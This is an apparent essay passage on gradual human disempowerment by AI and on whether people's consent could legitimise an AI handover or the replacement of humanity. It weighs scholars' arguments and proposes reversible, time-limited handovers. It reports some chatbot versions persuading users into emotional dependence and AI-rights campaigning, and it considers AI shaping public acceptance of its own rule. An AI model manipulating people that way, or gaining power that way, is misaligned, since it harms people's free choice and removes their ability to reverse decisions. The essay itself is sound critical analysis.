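
### Losing control without deciding to

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks may not hold if AI does enough of the tasks. In a 2025 paper, Kulveit and five co-authors, including the computer scientist David Duvenaud, described how this could happen through what they called *gradual disempowerment*. They argue that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can fill those roles, institutions lose a reason to look after people.

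Suppose that taxes on workers supply 70% of a government's revenue. A strike by a tenth of the workforce costs it about 7% of its revenue, which is enough to concern ministers. Decades later, AI does most of the work and taxes on human workers supply only 10%, so the same strike costs about 1%. Workers still have the right to strike, but striking puts much less pressure on the government.

Each step towards this future could be voluntary and sensible. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, Duvenaud predicts that companies will stop hiring because they expect better AI workers next year, and that people's jobs will increasingly consist of accepting suggestions from AI. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the company's codebase in September. A company that refused to delegate work to AI might lose to competitors that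 did, so most companies could contribute to the trend even if they disliked it.

Ball thinks believers in the silent consensus have overestimated the speed of this process. He says that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That is a reasonable point about the past few years, but Ball concedes that he could be wrong, especially if companies run by AI begin to outcompete those run by people.

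Duvenaud proposes tracking AI's influence, regulating it, helping people to organise and learning how to steer civilisation as a whole. The tracking matters for consent because people can't object to a transfer of power they haven't noticed.

Gradual change also creates a conflict between continuity and consent. The research on groups suggests that people are more willing to see a successor as the same group if the change is slow and the generations overlap. But a slow change may never give people a chance to accept or reject it as a whole. Citizens might approve every step over 60 years and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. A sudden handover with a referendum would feel like a bigger break with the past, but people would know what they were voting on.

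### Whether acceptance would make it right

If a survey in 2060 found that 80% of adults saw AI as humanity's rightful heir and were content for it to take over, their acceptance would surely carry some moral weight. Consent can make the difference between surgery and assault. But consent to surgery carries little weight if the surgeon lied, the patient had no other option, or a neighbour signed the form.

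AI systems could themselves cause people to accept AI. Bernard Williams held that people's acceptance of a power does not help to justify it if the power itself produced that acceptance. If an AI government ran the schools, its pupils' approval would not be evidence that it deserved to rule. The problem could start well before a handover, since people already learn about AI from chatbots. Kulveit points out that some versions of ChatGPT persuaded users to become emotionally dependent on them and to campaign for AI rights, though these versions were not especially wise. An AI can be more persuasive without being better at moral philosophy, and the merger studies suggest that reassurance can work even when it is false.

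People also adjust their wishes to what they can get, like the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The engineer whom Teslo quotes at the start of *Handing over humanity* seems to have partly done this. He says that rule by AI is "not my preferred outcome" but that he can see no other option. Such resignation should count for less than a free choice. Adjustment can also be pleasant. Some of the experts in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays* fear that people will happily hand over control because AI makes life easier, a state that one of them calls "happy addiction".

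But adapting to new circumstances isn't always a mistake. People who lose their sight often come to value their lives as much as before, and it would be insulting to tell them they are deceiving themselves. It matters whether people who have adapted could still choose otherwise. If people who had lived under AI for 20 years were free to return to human government, and had seen neighbouring countries do so, their decision to stay would mean much more than the contentment of people who couldn't return.

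A small group may also make the decision before anyone else can accept or reject it. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. Lavazza and Vilaça want someone to choose which human traits the successors should have, but they doubt there would be time for a democratic decision in an emergency, so they suggest letting an algorithm choose.

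Majority support would not solve this problem for replacement. If 80% of eight billion people were content to be the last generation, 1.6 billion would not be, and humanity would continue as long as some of them kept having children. Complete replacement would therefore require everyone to agree, or someone to kill the rest or stop them from having children. Handover is different because democracies regularly impose a majority's decision on a minority. But the minority usually accepts this because it can win the next election, and a permanent handover would take that chance away.

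Defenders of an AI successor can reply that all cultural change has these faults. Parents and schools shape children's values before the children can consent. Many people in 1850 would have been horrified by a society in which women vote, and few people now think their horror should have decided whether women could vote. This is also a problem for Kulveit's argument that our extinction would betray what our ancestors wanted, since we already ignore many of their wishes.

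The reply is right that the disapproval of past generations doesn't rule out a change, but it is less convincing that the approval of later generations is enough to justify one. We have better reasons to think votes for women were an improvement than that people today are used to them. Women demanded the vote while they were free to say what they thought of it, and opponents remained free to argue for taking it away. Replacing humanity, unlike ordinary cultural change, would also leave no humans to judge the result or reverse it.

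Defenders can also reply that rejecting AI may be no more thoughtful than accepting it. If the origins of acceptance make it suspect, the same is true of rejection. Tajfel's participants favoured their own group because of a meaningless label, and many people who tell pollsters they oppose rule by AI may be reacting in the same way. Politicians and campaigners can produce hostility to AI, just as companies can produce enthusiasm for it.

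Refusing to let AI replace humanity still has the advantage that people or their children can usually change their minds later. If a generation wrongly agreed, it would have no children to correct the mistake. Waiting does have drawbacks, since around 60 million people die every year and AI might save many of them by finding new treatments. But replacing humanity would not save any of these people, because they need better medicine.

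Refusing a handover has more serious consequences, because a government that used AI well might prevent wars or famines that human politicians would blunder into. A temporary handover could bring some of these benefits without relying on a single act of consent. For example, a country might give an AI control of its budget for ten years, after which control would return to parliament unless citizens voted to renew the arrangement. Citizens would have a real choice only if the country still had people who knew how to write a budget, so it would have to keep training economists and officials even though the AI could do their work better.
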